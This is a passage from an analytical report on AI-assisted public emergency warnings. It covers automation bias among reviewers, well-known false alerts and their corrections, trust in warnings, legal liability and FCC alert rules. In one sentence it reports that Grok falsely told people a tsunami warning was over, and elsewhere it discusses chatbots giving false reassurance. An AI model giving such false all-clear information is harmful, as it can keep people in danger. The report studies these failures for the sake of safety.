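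Results from professionals are more telling than those from students in a laboratory, who have little at stake and no expertise. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, they made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

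| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. If reviewers of warnings did no better than these radiologists, between 27 and 40 of the 50 wrong drafts in the earlier example would reach the public.

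Emergency managers reviewing AI-written warnings would probably catch more errors than radiologists reviewing AI readings of mammograms. Reading a mammogram takes judgement, and a radiologist can't look up the answer, but a reviewer with the commander's request can check most facts in a warning against it. A reviewer who reads only the draft loses that advantage. No comparable experiment seems to have tested emergency managers on AI-written warnings, so their true catch rate is unknown.

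Some evidence supports making a named person responsible. In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of this type. A signature can have the same effect if the signer expects to be asked how they checked the draft, but it probably has much less effect if everyone knows it is a formality.

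#### Translations the reviewer can't read

An approver who reads only English will catch none of the errors that occur only in the Vietnamese version. The value of c is then zero in the formula, and every wrong translation goes out with the approver's signature.

The closest evidence on what helps reviewers comes from medicine. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru and colleagues (2023) asked doctors to decide whether machine-translated emergency department discharge instructions were good enough to show patients. The doctors had an automatic quality estimate for some translations and a second machine's translation back into English for others.

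The quality estimate made doctors better at judging when to rely on a translation. The back-translation helped them detect more of the errors that could have harmed a patient, many of which the quality estimate missed. This is probably because a back-translation gives the doctor a sentence to compare with the original, rather than only an overall assessment.

For warnings, this suggests that the approver should read the back-translation before release instead of relying on scores like those on the National Weather Service's dashboard. Reading three sentences takes perhaps half a minute per language. Catching errors that disappear on the way back into English, like the one with Railroad, would still require someone who reads the language. An agency with one bilingual employee on duty should therefore ask that person to be the second approver, even if someone more senior is available.

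### Why a second reviewer may add little

On paper, a second reviewer is very effective. If both reviewers catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, the share of warnings that go out wrong is

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002

Two independent reviewers would both miss an error in 2 warnings out of 1,000, compared with 10 for a single reviewer. "Independent" here means that an error the first person missed is no harder than average for the second person to catch. That is seldom true, because some errors are harder to see than others.

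Take the 50 wrong drafts again. In each row of the table, either reviewer working alone catches exactly 40 of them.

| The 50 wrong drafts | Errors that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| Each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching any error, independently of the other | 2 |
| 30 errors that everyone catches, and 20 that each reviewer has an even chance of catching | 5 |
| 40 errors that everyone catches, and 10 that nobody could see in the draft | 10 |

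In the last row, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. The ten errors might involve a bridge that closed after the notes were written, or a translation that neither reviewer can read. This can happen without the reviewers influencing each other, if they look at the same text and lack the same information.

In practice, two reviewers influence each other. The second sees that a colleague has already approved the draft, and the first may check less carefully because someone else will look at it. If the draft names a plausible but wrong place, both reviewers read that name before they look at the request for the warning, which makes the right one harder to notice.

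*Automation bias and errors* (2000), another study by Skitka and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone, again using an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the aid had not reported and to follow a wrong instruction. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. The crews worked side by side at the same display, as two officials would when reviewing a draft on a shared screen.

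The remedy is to give the second person something to check the draft against. They could read the commander's request first, write down the place, time and action, and only then open the warning. It would be better to phone the command post and ask for those three facts again, which would also catch a mistake in the request or a road that had closed since it was made. The call takes a minute or two. That delay is trivial for a river that takes all night to rise but may not be for a flash flood in a canyon, so the agency should decide beforehand which hazards get the shorter procedure.

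A second language model is a doubtful substitute for the second person. If it receives the same notes, it lacks the same information, and if it comes from the same supplier, it may well make the same kinds of mistakes as the first model. Fixed rules are cruder than a tired reader but fail in different ways. The rule against square brackets, for example, will catch every unfilled blank, even at four in the morning, but nothing else, so an agency needs several such rules as well as a reviewer.

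### Three failures that test the procedure

Hawaii, Los Angeles County and Maryland all sent wrong warnings that would have been hard to stop with a quick look at the draft. None of these warnings is known to have involved AI.

| Failure | What the sender had on the screen | Step most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | A live missile alert, selected during a drill | Approval by a second officer |
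| Los Angeles County, January 2025 | The right message for the right area | A check of the message as it left the software |
| Maryland, November 2026 | A believable phone number (how it got there is unknown) | Dialling the number |

#### Hawaii

At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency began an unannounced missile drill. The supervisor phoned the officers who had just come on duty and played a recording that imitated a call from the US Pacific Command. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle departed from the drill script and included the sentence "this is not a drill".

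Three officers heard the call on a speakerphone. At 8:07 the officer at the alert terminal picked a template from a menu that mixed live alerts with tests. The officer clicked yes at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and phones across the state displayed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

The day shift supervisor thought the drill was for the night shift, so wasn't there to intervene. According to Wiley, the other officers who heard the recording knew it was an exercise. The officer who sent the alert wrote that he or she had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. The FCC's investigators could not interview the officer, so they couldn't rule out that the officer had recognised the drill and picked the wrong template by accident.

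The two explanations call for different safeguards. If the officer chose the wrong menu item by mistake, a preview of the text or a separate screen for tests would probably have been enough, but Hawaii had neither. The confirmation question was the same for a test and a live alert, and it didn't display the message again. But an officer who believed that a missile was coming would have read a preview, found it correct and sent it.

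Approval by a second officer deals with both cases, since the colleagues in the room knew that it was a drill. Before that morning, the agency didn't require a second warning officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the FCC's final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The state's own inquiry blamed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

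The colleagues had heard the same recording on the same speaker, so they were not strictly independent reviewers. They happened to hear it correctly. If the word "exercise" had been missing from the recording, all three might have believed it, and only a call back to the Pacific Command would have exposed the mistake. When the agency's director contacted the command at 8:10, it already knew that there had been no launch. Such a call is quick, but it is hard to require when, according to the broadcast version of the alert, a missile may hit within minutes.

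#### Los Angeles County

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire, in the San Fernando Valley. It went to the whole county, which has about ten million people.

Congressman Robert Garcia's inquiry found that officials had correctly coded the alert for the smaller area, but that the location was not saved into the federal channel (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to Garcia's office, the software, from a company called Genasys, did not warn the county that the area was missing or that the alert would therefore go to everyone. Los Angeles County knew of no obvious anomaly on the screen while staff wrote and sent the message. Staff discovered the error only when the alert reached the public.

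The reason the area went missing is less certain. Genasys, the supplier, believes a network disruption was responsible, but this is unconfirmed. It traced the problem to version 2 of the product's user interface but has never managed to reproduce the error. Garcia's report suggested that the consultants reviewing the county's response to the fires might look further into that explanation, but KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that their review left out the false alert altogether. One county official said the review covered only two other fires, while the county's press office said Garcia's report had already dealt with the matter.

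More reviewers or a more careful review would not have stopped this alert, because the draft deserved approval. The check has to come after approval, on the file that the software is about to transmit. A fixed rule could compare the warning area in that file with the approved one and block the message if they differ.

Genasys has since added a prompt that warns users when an alert is about to go to the entire county. This is sensible, but it would have worked in January 2025 only if the alert's target area was lost before the prompt's check. If the area was lost later, the user would have seen nothing unusual. Nobody can test the prompt against this fault because it can't be reproduced. Before passing an alert on, the federal gateway could send back a receipt showing the area it had received. This would reveal the loss even if it happened after the prompt's check, but it would require a change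 to the gateway and delay alerts slightly.

The second step of the procedure would have reduced the harm. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) reproduces the message, which told people that an evacuation warning had been issued "in your area" but named neither the fire nor a neighbourhood. People in Long Beach and San Pedro, far from the flames, couldn't tell from the message that it wasn't for them. It referred them to a website they couldn't open, probably because so many people tried at once. A reviewer who tested the link beforehand would have found it working.

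The county had good reason to automate the map. Before it adopted standard evacuation zones, staff drew each area by hand and moved files between several systems, which the county describes as slow, subjective and prone to error. Selecting a named zone prevents most of those errors. But unlike a badly drawn area, the failure that replaced them was not visible to a colleague.

#### Maryland

On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, high winds closed the Chesapeake Bay Bridge shortly before noon. WCBM's *Maryland Bay Bridge alert mistakenly directs callers to sex hotline* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Emergency Management sent an alert at about 3 p.m. on behalf of the Maryland Transportation Authority. The alert told people to avoid the area and gave a website and a phone number for more information, but the number belonged to a sex hotline.

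The authority's information line is 1-877-BAYSPAN. *Sturm-Warnung führte Lenker zu Sex-Hotline*, an article on the Austrian news site Heute, reports that the alert gave 1-800-BAYSPAN instead, and that a travel advisory two days earlier had given the right number. The Turkish report *ABD'de resmi mesaj skandalı! Cinsel ilişki hattına yönlendirdiler* cites an archive of alerts in which the mistake appears twice, at 3:02 and 3:32 p.m. The bridge reopened at 3:35 p.m.

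By the end of November, no cause was public. The authority's spokesman, Brad Tanner, acknowledged the error and said the agency took it very seriously. Seo Hee-won (2026), relaying The Washington Post's account for South Korea's Electronic Times, notes that it isn't known how the number got into the message. IBTimes UK's *Maryland Emergency Alert Directs Thanksgiving Drivers to Sex Hotline* (2026) adds that officials had not publicly established who was responsible. A typing slip is the obvious guess, since 1-800 is the most familiar American toll-free prefix. A language model might make the same substitution for a similar reason, but no source suggests that one wrote this alert.

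Dialling the number would have exposed the mistake in seconds, whatever its cause. Reading it probably wouldn't have, because "BAYSPAN" looks right for a bridge across a bay and readers tend to skip over the prefix. The second alert, half an hour later, was another chance to catch the error. If someone reused the earlier text, as is natural when only a detail or two has changed, they may have treated it as already checked.

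The alert also passed between two agencies. One sent it and the other runs the phone line, so each could reasonably have assumed that the other had checked the number. The Transportation Authority's staff would have been the better reviewers, because they give out 1-877-BAYSPAN all year. A fixed rule in the software would be more dependable still. Writers could choose from a list of approved numbers and websites for each agency, but a colleague would have to confirm any new one. Someone would still have to dial the listed numbers now and then, because organisations change their numbers and somebody else can take over the old ones.

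## Correcting a wrong warning and its effect on later trust

Maryland's emergency agency sent the wrong phone number twice, half an hour apart. Once a mistake like that gets past review, the harm depends largely on how soon the agency corrects it and how many people see the correction.

### Cancelling an alert and correcting it

In the United States, the alerting authority that issued a warning can cancel it without FEMA's approval. Phone carriers and broadcasters can't step in. Neither phone alerts nor the broadcast system lets them question whether an alert is a mistake, according to an FCC official's Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018).

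Cancelling an alert stops its delivery, so phones that were switched off or out of range won't receive it later. Phones that already have it still show it, and the authority has to send a second alert to tell their owners that the first was wrong.

Hawaii's agency took 33 minutes to send a correction after cancelling its false missile alert. According to DHS OIG, it cancelled the alert at 8:12 a.m., five minutes after sending it, but officials weren't sure how to issue a false alarm message. They called FEMA at 8:26, got no answer, and reached someone at 8:30. Radio World, a trade publication for broadcasters, reports that a supervisor logged in to create the correction at 8:31. It went out at 8:45.

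The agency knew by 8:10 that there was no missile, three minutes into the 38-minute delay. Officials knew they didn't need permission to send a correction, but they wanted advice on which type of message to use. The drill checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. In its final report, quoted by the local news site Maui Now, the FCC found the lack of preparation "largely responsible" for the delay. A correction written in advance, with the message type already chosen, could have gone out within minutes.

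When the danger is real and only a detail is wrong, the issuer should update the warning rather than cancel it. Maryland's drivers still needed to know about the bridge, so the right correction was to update the number.

Correction was harder for Los Angeles County in January 2025 because its evacuation warning was a false alarm for most of the county's ten million people but correct for those near the Kenneth Fire. Telling everyone to disregard it could have persuaded people near the fire to stay. According to LAist, a local news outlet, the correction specified that the original warning was for West Hills.

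### How long corrections took

Down To Earth's *False alerts bring about credibility issues, reputational harms and alert fatigue* puts the delay in Los Angeles at 22 minutes, while a letter from the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) puts it at about 20. Down To Earth also describes a false alert in Ontario in January 2020, when a duty officer mistakenly told millions of people around Toronto that there was an incident at the Pickering nuclear plant.

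The United Arab Emirates sent a false missile alert on 26 June 2026, just after 5:15 p.m. according to Arab News' *Technical malfunction sends missile alert in error in Dubai*. The interior ministry told people to disregard it "minutes later", according to The Peninsula's *UAE says technical malfunction in early warning system resolved* (2026), but neither report gives the exact time of the correction. In a statement carried by the state news agency, WAM (2026), the emergency authority blamed an unexpected technical malfunction and didn't mention AI.

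| False alert | Sent | Corrected on phones | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2026 (earthquake) | 12:40 p.m. | 12:48 p.m. | About 8 minutes |
| Los Angeles, 2025 (wildfire) | 3:56 p.m. | About 4:18 p.m. | About 22 minutes |
| Hawaii, 2018 (missile) | 8:07 a.m. | 8:45 a.m. | 38 minutes |
| Ontario, 2020 (nuclear plant) | 7:23 a.m. | About 9:11 a.m. | 108 minutes |
| UAE, 2026 (missile) | Just after 5:15 p.m. | Minutes later | Exact figure not given |

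A delay in correcting a warning matters less when people can discover the mistake for themselves. Japan's correction came about ten minutes after the real earthquake began. By then, S waves would have travelled about 2,400 kilometres, so most people in the warned area could tell that no strong shaking was coming. Radiation is invisible, so people in Toronto had no such sign during the 108 minutes before their correction.

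Even a quick correction can come too late to stop automated systems from acting on a false warning. In August 2016, the Japan Meteorological Agency withdrew a false forecast of a magnitude 9 earthquake within seconds. But Antena 3's *La Agencia Meteorológica de Japón pide perdón por una falsa alarma* reports that several phone apps and railway companies had already picked it up. Trains in the Tokyo area ran up to ten minutes late.

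### Why people miss the correction

A phone may have a signal when the false alert goes out and none when the correction does. Suppose that each message reaches 90% of phones, and that receiving one doesn't make a phone any more likely to receive the other. Then

share of phones that get only the false alert = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Among ten million phones, that is 900,000. The true figure would probably be lower because some phones miss both messages. McGinnis notes that some handsets can't receive these alerts and that users can turn off all but presidential ones.

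The false alert also stays on the phone. *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018), testimony by the head of the FCC's public safety bureau, describes a new rule that alerts must stay available for 24 hours unless the user deletes them. People can then reread a real warning, but they can also find a false one hours later.

In Los Angeles, phones received messages that were no longer active, which Los Angeles County calls "echo" alerts. People reported them over the following days, after the county had checked that the federal system held no active messages.

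A loud correction is harder to miss but can frighten people again. In October 2026, Japan used the same alarm for a wrong warning and its correction, and the second alarm frightened some people again. In Los Angeles, LAist found the first correction as loud as the false alert, but no loud message followed another false alarm at around 4 a.m.

In the UAE, alerts sent between 9 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. use a high tone, and the message ending the alert uses a quieter, ordinary text tone (The National, 2026). At night, both messages use the ordinary tone. Someone who takes shelter during the day and leaves the phone in another room could easily miss the second message. For a daytime false alarm, a loud correction seems worth the extra fright, because the people who obeyed the first message need it most. At night, a loud correction would also wake many people who had slept through the false alert.

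Broadcasters and other services have to carry the correction too. During Japan's October alert, television presenters urged viewers to take shelter and public loudspeakers broadcast emergency messages, according to Blu Radio's *Por error, Japón lanzó alerta por el terremoto más devastador* (2026). Hawaii's agency announced the false alarm on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20 a.m., 25 minutes before it sent the correction to phones. People sheltering away from their windows, as the broadcast alert instructed, may not have been checking social media.

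People in Hawaii who saw the post correcting the false alert had to trust it over an official emergency alert. That was reasonable in Hawaii, but social media posts can also be wrong, as when Grok falsely claimed in 2025 that a tsunami warning was over. The FCC recommends sending corrections over the same systems as the false alert and any other available channels, which gives people less reason to rely on unofficial posts.

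### Corrections in several languages

Correcting the English version of an alert does not automatically correct its translations. If the mistake is in the original, an agency has to correct every language version it has released.

A broadcaster may also carry only one of the versions. Fowlkes reports that more than twice as many participants in the broadcast alert system retransmitted the Spanish version of a national test in 2017 as in 2016. If the number of participants was similar in both years, fewer than half retransmitted it in 2016. These were tests of ordinary alerts, but a Spanish correction would depend on the same stations.

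A machine translation that drops the "no" from "There is no missile threat" would repeat the false alarm. A correction usually contains few facts, mainly which alert was wrong, when it was sent and whether any danger remains, so it is well suited to a template that people translate and check in advance.

Someone may have copied the false alert into a chat group and translated it with a phone app. The agency can't recall that copy, but it can state the time of the false alert in the correction so that people can match the two messages, whatever language they read them in.

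### Harm before the correction arrives

Jammed phone lines are among the best-documented effects of false alarms. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* reports that 911 was so congested after the missile alert that many calls failed to connect. People with unrelated emergencies, such as a heart attack or a house fire, needed the same line. Radio World reports that lines to and from the emergency agency were also congested as it tried to undo the alert. The 2016 forecast in Japan overwhelmed mobile networks in parts of Tokyo.

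The physical danger of a wrong warning depends on what it tells people to do. An earthquake alert usually asks for a few seconds of self-protection. CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* reports no widespread panic in October 2026, although the government acknowledged the burden on people who had taken shelter. Hawaii's broadcast message told drivers to pull over and either enter a building or lie on the floor. FCC officials testified to widespread panic there but gave no count of injuries.

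If 1% of Los Angeles County's residents had evacuated because of the false alert, 100,000 people would have been travelling needlessly, some of them on routes that people near the fires needed. The alert reduced this risk by telling people to be ready to evacuate rather than to leave at once.

Missed warnings, content errors and false reassurance can instead keep people in danger or send them the wrong way. This harm is harder to trace, because someone who stays at home after a chatbot said the warning was over may not phone anyone about it. If that person dies in the flood, the record may show only that they didn't evacuate.

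No source attributes a death or injury to any of the AI errors described so far. The known harms are smaller, such as worried calls to dispatchers in Boulder and police time spent checking a false report in Orange. But harm from false reassurance is so hard to trace that the lack of reported deaths or injuries is only weak evidence that nobody has been hurt.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

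Officials often assume that wrong warnings reduce trust in later ones. Fowlkes told Congress that Hawaii's "cry of 'wolf'" had damaged the credibility of alerts, but she gave no measurement of the damage.

Researchers can study this with the false-alarm ratio:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / all warnings issued

If a county issues 40 warnings and the danger does not appear after 30 of them, its false alarm ratio is 75%. If false alarms weaken trust, people in counties with high ratios should respond less to later warnings.

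Fadurudeen, who studied AI weather assistants, summarises two studies that reached different conclusions. Trainor and colleagues found that a county's false-alarm ratio predicted how people responded to warnings. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and concluded that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

In Trainor and colleagues' study, a county's false alarm ratio did not predict how often residents believed they had experienced false alarms. Residents also defined a false alarm in widely different ways. Both findings make the link between the ratio and behaviour hard to interpret. People may learn from experience without keeping an accurate count, or counties with high ratios may differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

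Two alerts in the UAE show why definitions of a false alarm vary. Witherspoon (2026), in *UAE says Iran targeted its territory with two missiles*, distinguishes the false alarm in June from a July alert about an attack that never entered the country's territory, but a resident who took shelter both times might well count both as false alarms.

Fadurudeen calls the evidence mixed and doesn't explain why the two studies differ. The findings may not contradict each other, because an effect can be real and still be smaller than officials fear. The difference could also be regional, since people in the south-east may have different experience of severe weather. Studies can also reach different conclusions because they define false alarms or measure responses differently. The evidence here isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

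Even a small effect could matter, as the rule for earthquake alerts shows. In the earlier example, a missed warning cost 19 times as much as a false alarm, so it made sense to warn at a probability above 5%. Now suppose that each false alarm cuts the share of people who respond to the next real warning from 60% to 57%. That loses a twentieth of the next warning's benefit, so

new cost of a false alarm = 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95

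new threshold = 1.95 / (1.95 + 19) = 9%

A drop of three percentage points nearly doubles the probability needed to justify a warning. If missed warnings also damage trust, that threshold would be somewhat lower. An agency therefore needs to know the size of the effect, and surveys that find only that people still broadly trust warnings don't measure it.

False alarms can also reduce how many people later warnings reach, an effect that surveys of attitudes may not capture. Someone annoyed by a false alarm can turn off most phone alerts, forget about it, and then miss a warning they might have responded to.

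It is also unclear whether findings about ordinary weather warnings apply to mistakes like Hawaii's. People may more easily forgive a reasonable forecast that looks wrong because a storm changed course than a missile alert sent by mistake during a drill. The UAE had a real missile alert on 18 August, less than two months after its false one in June. A survey comparing people who remembered the false alert with people who had missed it could show whether it affected how many took shelter in August.

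### Trust in warnings written by AI

If people learn that AI wrote a mistaken warning, they may trust the next one less than they would after a human mistake. In 2025, researchers described an experiment to test this with 420 participants from a densely populated, disaster-prone community.

Each participant would see a simulated social media feed with an evacuation post about an approaching hurricane. The researchers planned four versions, which varied two things:

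| | Correct instructions | Wrong shelter address and route |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as written by AI | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Labelled as written by a person | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Participants would then rate the post's credibility and trustworthiness and say how likely they were to follow it, share it or help others. The researchers predicted that people would find the AI posts less credible and that a mistake would damage trust more when AI had made it. Their published summary does not include results.

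The key measure is the extra damage from an AI mistake:

(trust in version 1 − trust in version 2) − (trust in version 3 − trust in version 4)

With 105 people in each group, the standard error of this figure is about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a little over half a standard deviation. That is about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. A finding of no significant difference would not rule out a smaller effect that still mattered.

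Local people should easily recognise the planned mistake, so the experiment can show how people react to an error they notice. Many evacuees, however, would discover a wrong shelter address only when they got there. Participants would also know from the start who had written the post. An agency might lose more trust if people learned only after a mistake that it had used a chatbot, but none of the four versions tests that.

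The prediction that people find AI text less credible is also uncertain. Viewers of the University of Texas adverts often found the AI versions more credible, though people may react differently when a message tells them to leave home immediately. An agency planning to label its AI-assisted warnings could test the label on correct and mistaken warnings during drills, and record both what people do and how much they say they trust the message.

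## Who answers for a wrong automated warning

Suppose a river is rising towards a neighbourhood and the authorities order everyone to leave. An AI system translates the order into Vietnamese, but the translation tells people to stay at home. A resident who reads only Vietnamese stays and drowns.

The family could try to sue the authority that issued the warning, the official who approved it, the company that supplied the translation software, the carrier or broadcaster that delivered it, or a search company whose AI summary repeated the error. To win damages for negligence, they would usually have to prove that the defendant owed the resident a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused the death. Even then, the claim could fail if the defendant has legal immunity. No court seems to have ruled on a death caused by an AI-translated warning, so any prediction has to rest on older cases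 about forecasts, lighthouses and flight charts.

### The authority that issued the warning

If the authority is a US federal agency such as the National Weather Service, the family can sue only as far as the Federal Tort Claims Act allows. That law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but one of its exceptions covers "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgement and policy, even if officials abuse their discretion.

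A leading forecast case began in November 1980, when two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after hearing a forecast of good weather. The appeal court's opinion, *Brown v. United States* (Aldrich, 1986), describes winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet. Three men died when one boat sank, and the sea swept a fourth man off the other. A weather buoy near the fishing grounds had been giving erratic wind readings since September, so the national centre had stopped passing them to forecasters. The trial judge found that, with good data from the buoy, the Weather Service should have forecast the storm in time for the boats to return. The magazine Weatherwise reports that the court awarded the plaintiffs $1.25 million.

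The appeals court reversed the decision. Aldrich contrasted the buoy with a lighthouse in a 1955 Supreme Court case, *Indian Towing*. The Coast Guard had let the light go out while an official list still advertised it. The government had no duty to provide a lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to rely on one, it had to take care to keep the light working. In *Brown*, the government had never claimed that the buoy was supplying wind data. It had only made a forecast with less information than it might have had, and Aldrich did not think judges should decide how many buoys or computers a weather service needs.

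Aldrich acknowledged that another federal appeal court had ruled differently, finding the Coast Guard liable for marking a danger inadequately even though the agency had no duty to mark it.

#### Is a wrong translation more like the lighthouse or the buoy?

The family would say the lighthouse. The government had already decided that people should leave, and then told some of them the opposite. They could find some support in a case about a plane crash in 2003 that killed two pilots. Kagan, West and colleagues, in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, the government's 2009 brief to the Supreme Court, set out the test that courts use:

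1. Did the employee have a choice? There is none if a law, regulation or policy prescribes a specific action.
2. If so, was it the kind of choice that involves policy, such as how to spend money or how to avoid warning too often?

The plane's owner and insurer blamed severe turbulence that the Weather Service had not forecast. The agency's instructions said that an advisory "will be issued" when such turbulence occurs or forecasters expect it. The courts held that deciding whether there was turbulence was discretionary, but the trial court treated issuing the advisory as a duty once a meteorologist had made that decision. The claim failed because no meteorologist had decided that there was severe turbulence. The flood example differs because someone had decided that people must leave.

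The government would argue that the buoy case applies, because it has too few bilingual staff and its choice to publish machine translations that nobody had read was a decision about resources. It could also point to the notice on the Weather Service's translations that the English text is the authorised version. Aldrich wrote that the important word in the lighthouse rule was "justified", meaning that people must have good reason to rely on the service. A court might find that the notice removes that reason, though that would be harsh on someone who couldn't read the English.

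It would be a closer case than *Brown*, but the government's argument about resources is strong.

 

An agency's own rules could change the result. If its policy requires a bilingual employee to read every translated evacuation order and staff skip that step, the exception no longer applies, because the policy left them no choice. An agency with no review policy may therefore be safer in court than one that has a good policy but doesn't follow it.

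#### Misstatements and floods

A second exception bars claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the exception covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones. The family's best answer to the first exception is that the government misstated its own order, but that makes their claim look like one about misrepresentation. They could reply that misrepresentation claims have mostly concerned financial loss, as the Supreme Court noted in *Neustadt*, and that their complaint is about a carelessly run safety service.

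Because the danger was a flood, the government might have another defence. In the Eighth Circuit's *National Mfg. Co. v. United States* (1954), businesses sued over allegedly negligent forecasts for the Kansas River. The government won, relying first on a 1928 flood-control law under which "no liability of any kind" attaches to the United States for flood damage. In 1986 the Supreme Court applied that law to deaths, but in 2001 it narrowed the law, which might therefore not cover a river without federal flood-control works.

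Most evacuation orders come from counties and cities, which are covered by state law rather than the Federal Tort Claims Act. State laws vary. California's Emergency Services Act, for example, has its own exception for discretionary functions. Many states also hold that an emergency service owes its duty to the public as a whole and not to any one resident. In *Legal Implications of Forecasting*, Baum found that courts had rejected claims over inaccurate forecasts because of immunity, the lack of a duty or the uncertainty of weather prediction. Uncertainty would not help a county whose automated warning said "stay" instead of "leave", because even a careful forecast can be wrong about the weather, but reversing an instruction is not a forecasting error.

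### The official who approved it

A federal employee who makes a careless mistake at work is personally immune, so a victim's family has to sue the government instead. The employee stays immune even if an exception protects the government too, and the family then recovers nothing from either. State rules differ, but many protect officials unless they were reckless or acted in bad faith.

An official who approved a Vietnamese text without being able to read it might not have been careless if the agency had given them no other way to check it. Someone more senior decided to set up the system that way. The official would more likely have been careless if the screen had shown a back-translation, "stay at home", and they had approved the text without looking at it.

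A wrong warning is more likely to lead to professional consequences than to a damages award. Hawaii's emergency agency fired the officer who sent the false missile alert in 2018, and its director resigned.

### The software supplier

A private supplier has no sovereign immunity, so it may be the family's most promising defendant. In *Bad Weather?*, a review of forecasters' legal exposure, Klein and Pielke advised private forecasters to limit their exposure to lawsuits. Baum suggested that private forecasters could become liable as technology changed.

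The family could claim that the supplier was negligent, for instance by selling the system for evacuation orders without testing whether it confused "leave" and "stay". They could also claim that the software was a defective product, which in many states would spare them from proving carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether information can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy.

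In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), however, the same appeal court treated a flight chart as a product. The chart's publisher, Jeppesen, had based it on a faulty government landing procedure, and the court upheld a verdict against the company over a crash. This case is closer to the flood example because Jeppesen and the translation supplier both turned official safety information into a form that people would follow directly. The translation supplier's position is arguably worse, because the information it received was correct.

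The supplier has defences too. If a federal agency approved precise specifications and the software met them, the supplier may share some of the government's protection, provided it disclosed the dangers it knew about. The supplier may also have told the agency to have a person review every translation. Its contract with the agency might cap what it has to pay, but the cap usually wouldn't bind the family.

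### Carriers and broadcasters

Mobile carriers have the clearest protection. Under the WARN Act of 2006, which created the legal basis for phone alerts, a carrier that meets its obligations is not liable to any subscriber or user for harm resulting from an alert it transmitted or failed to transmit. The protection also covers the carrier's employees, vendors and agents.

This protection has limits, and a carrier that broke the rules, for example by sending the alert to the wrong area, could lose it. "Vendors" here means the carrier's own suppliers, so a company that sold translation software to the county would not qualify merely because its text travelled over a phone network. The clause bars claims by subscribers and users, so it might not bar a claim by a neighbour who heard about the alert from someone else, though that person would struggle to show that the carrier owed them a duty.

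This makes sense as policy because a carrier can't tell whether an instruction like "stay at home" is wrong, and it might leave a voluntary system if it had to pay for every mistake in an alert. The clause doesn't cover broadcasters, who would have to argue that they relayed an official message they had no reason to doubt. That argument would probably succeed unless someone had told them about the error.

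The FCC's rules on false alerts mostly address misuse of the emergency tones rather than wrong automated warnings. They forbid anyone to broadcast the tones except in a real emergency, an authorised test or certain public service announcements. In 2015 iHeartMedia paid a $1 million penalty after a radio show played the tones and set off alerts in several states. A broadcaster that discovers it has sent a false alert must also report it to the FCC within 24 hours.

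The flood was real, so a station that broadcast the tones with the wrong translation would not have misused them. It is less clear whether the message would count as a "false alert" that the station must report. The duty to report falls on broadcasters, cable companies and similar services, not on the county that made the mistake. If the county sent the message only to phones, perhaps nobody would have to report it.

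### The FCC's June 2026 order

On 25 June 2026 the FCC adopted new rules for the broadcast alert system and proposed further changes to broadcast and phone alerts. Its news release, FCC (2026), does not mention AI, and none of the measures it lists would check a warning's wording or translation.

The binding rules are meant to protect alert equipment from hackers. In late 2025, attackers took over several radio stations' equipment and broadcast emergency tones along with an offensive song. Stations and cable systems must use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and put their equipment behind a firewall or something similar. They have 60 days to comply after the rules appear in the Federal Register. The FCC estimates that compliance will cost no more than $26 million a year. It left out phone alerts because nobody has reported a successful attack on them, and it dropped a 2022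 proposal that would have made companies report break-ins to their systems.

One of the proposals would require stations to reject any alert in the Common Alerting Protocol that lacks a digital signature. At present they must reject one with an invalid signature but may broadcast one with none. A signature works like this:

fingerprint = hash(message)

signature = fingerprint encrypted with the sender's private key

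The station decrypts the signature with the sender's public key and compares the result with its own hash of the message it received. If even one letter has changed since signing, the two hashes differ and the station rejects the message. But the check only detects changes made after signing, so a message that already said "stay" instead of "leave" when it was signed would pass.

| When "leave" becomes "stay" | Result of the signature check |
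|---|---|
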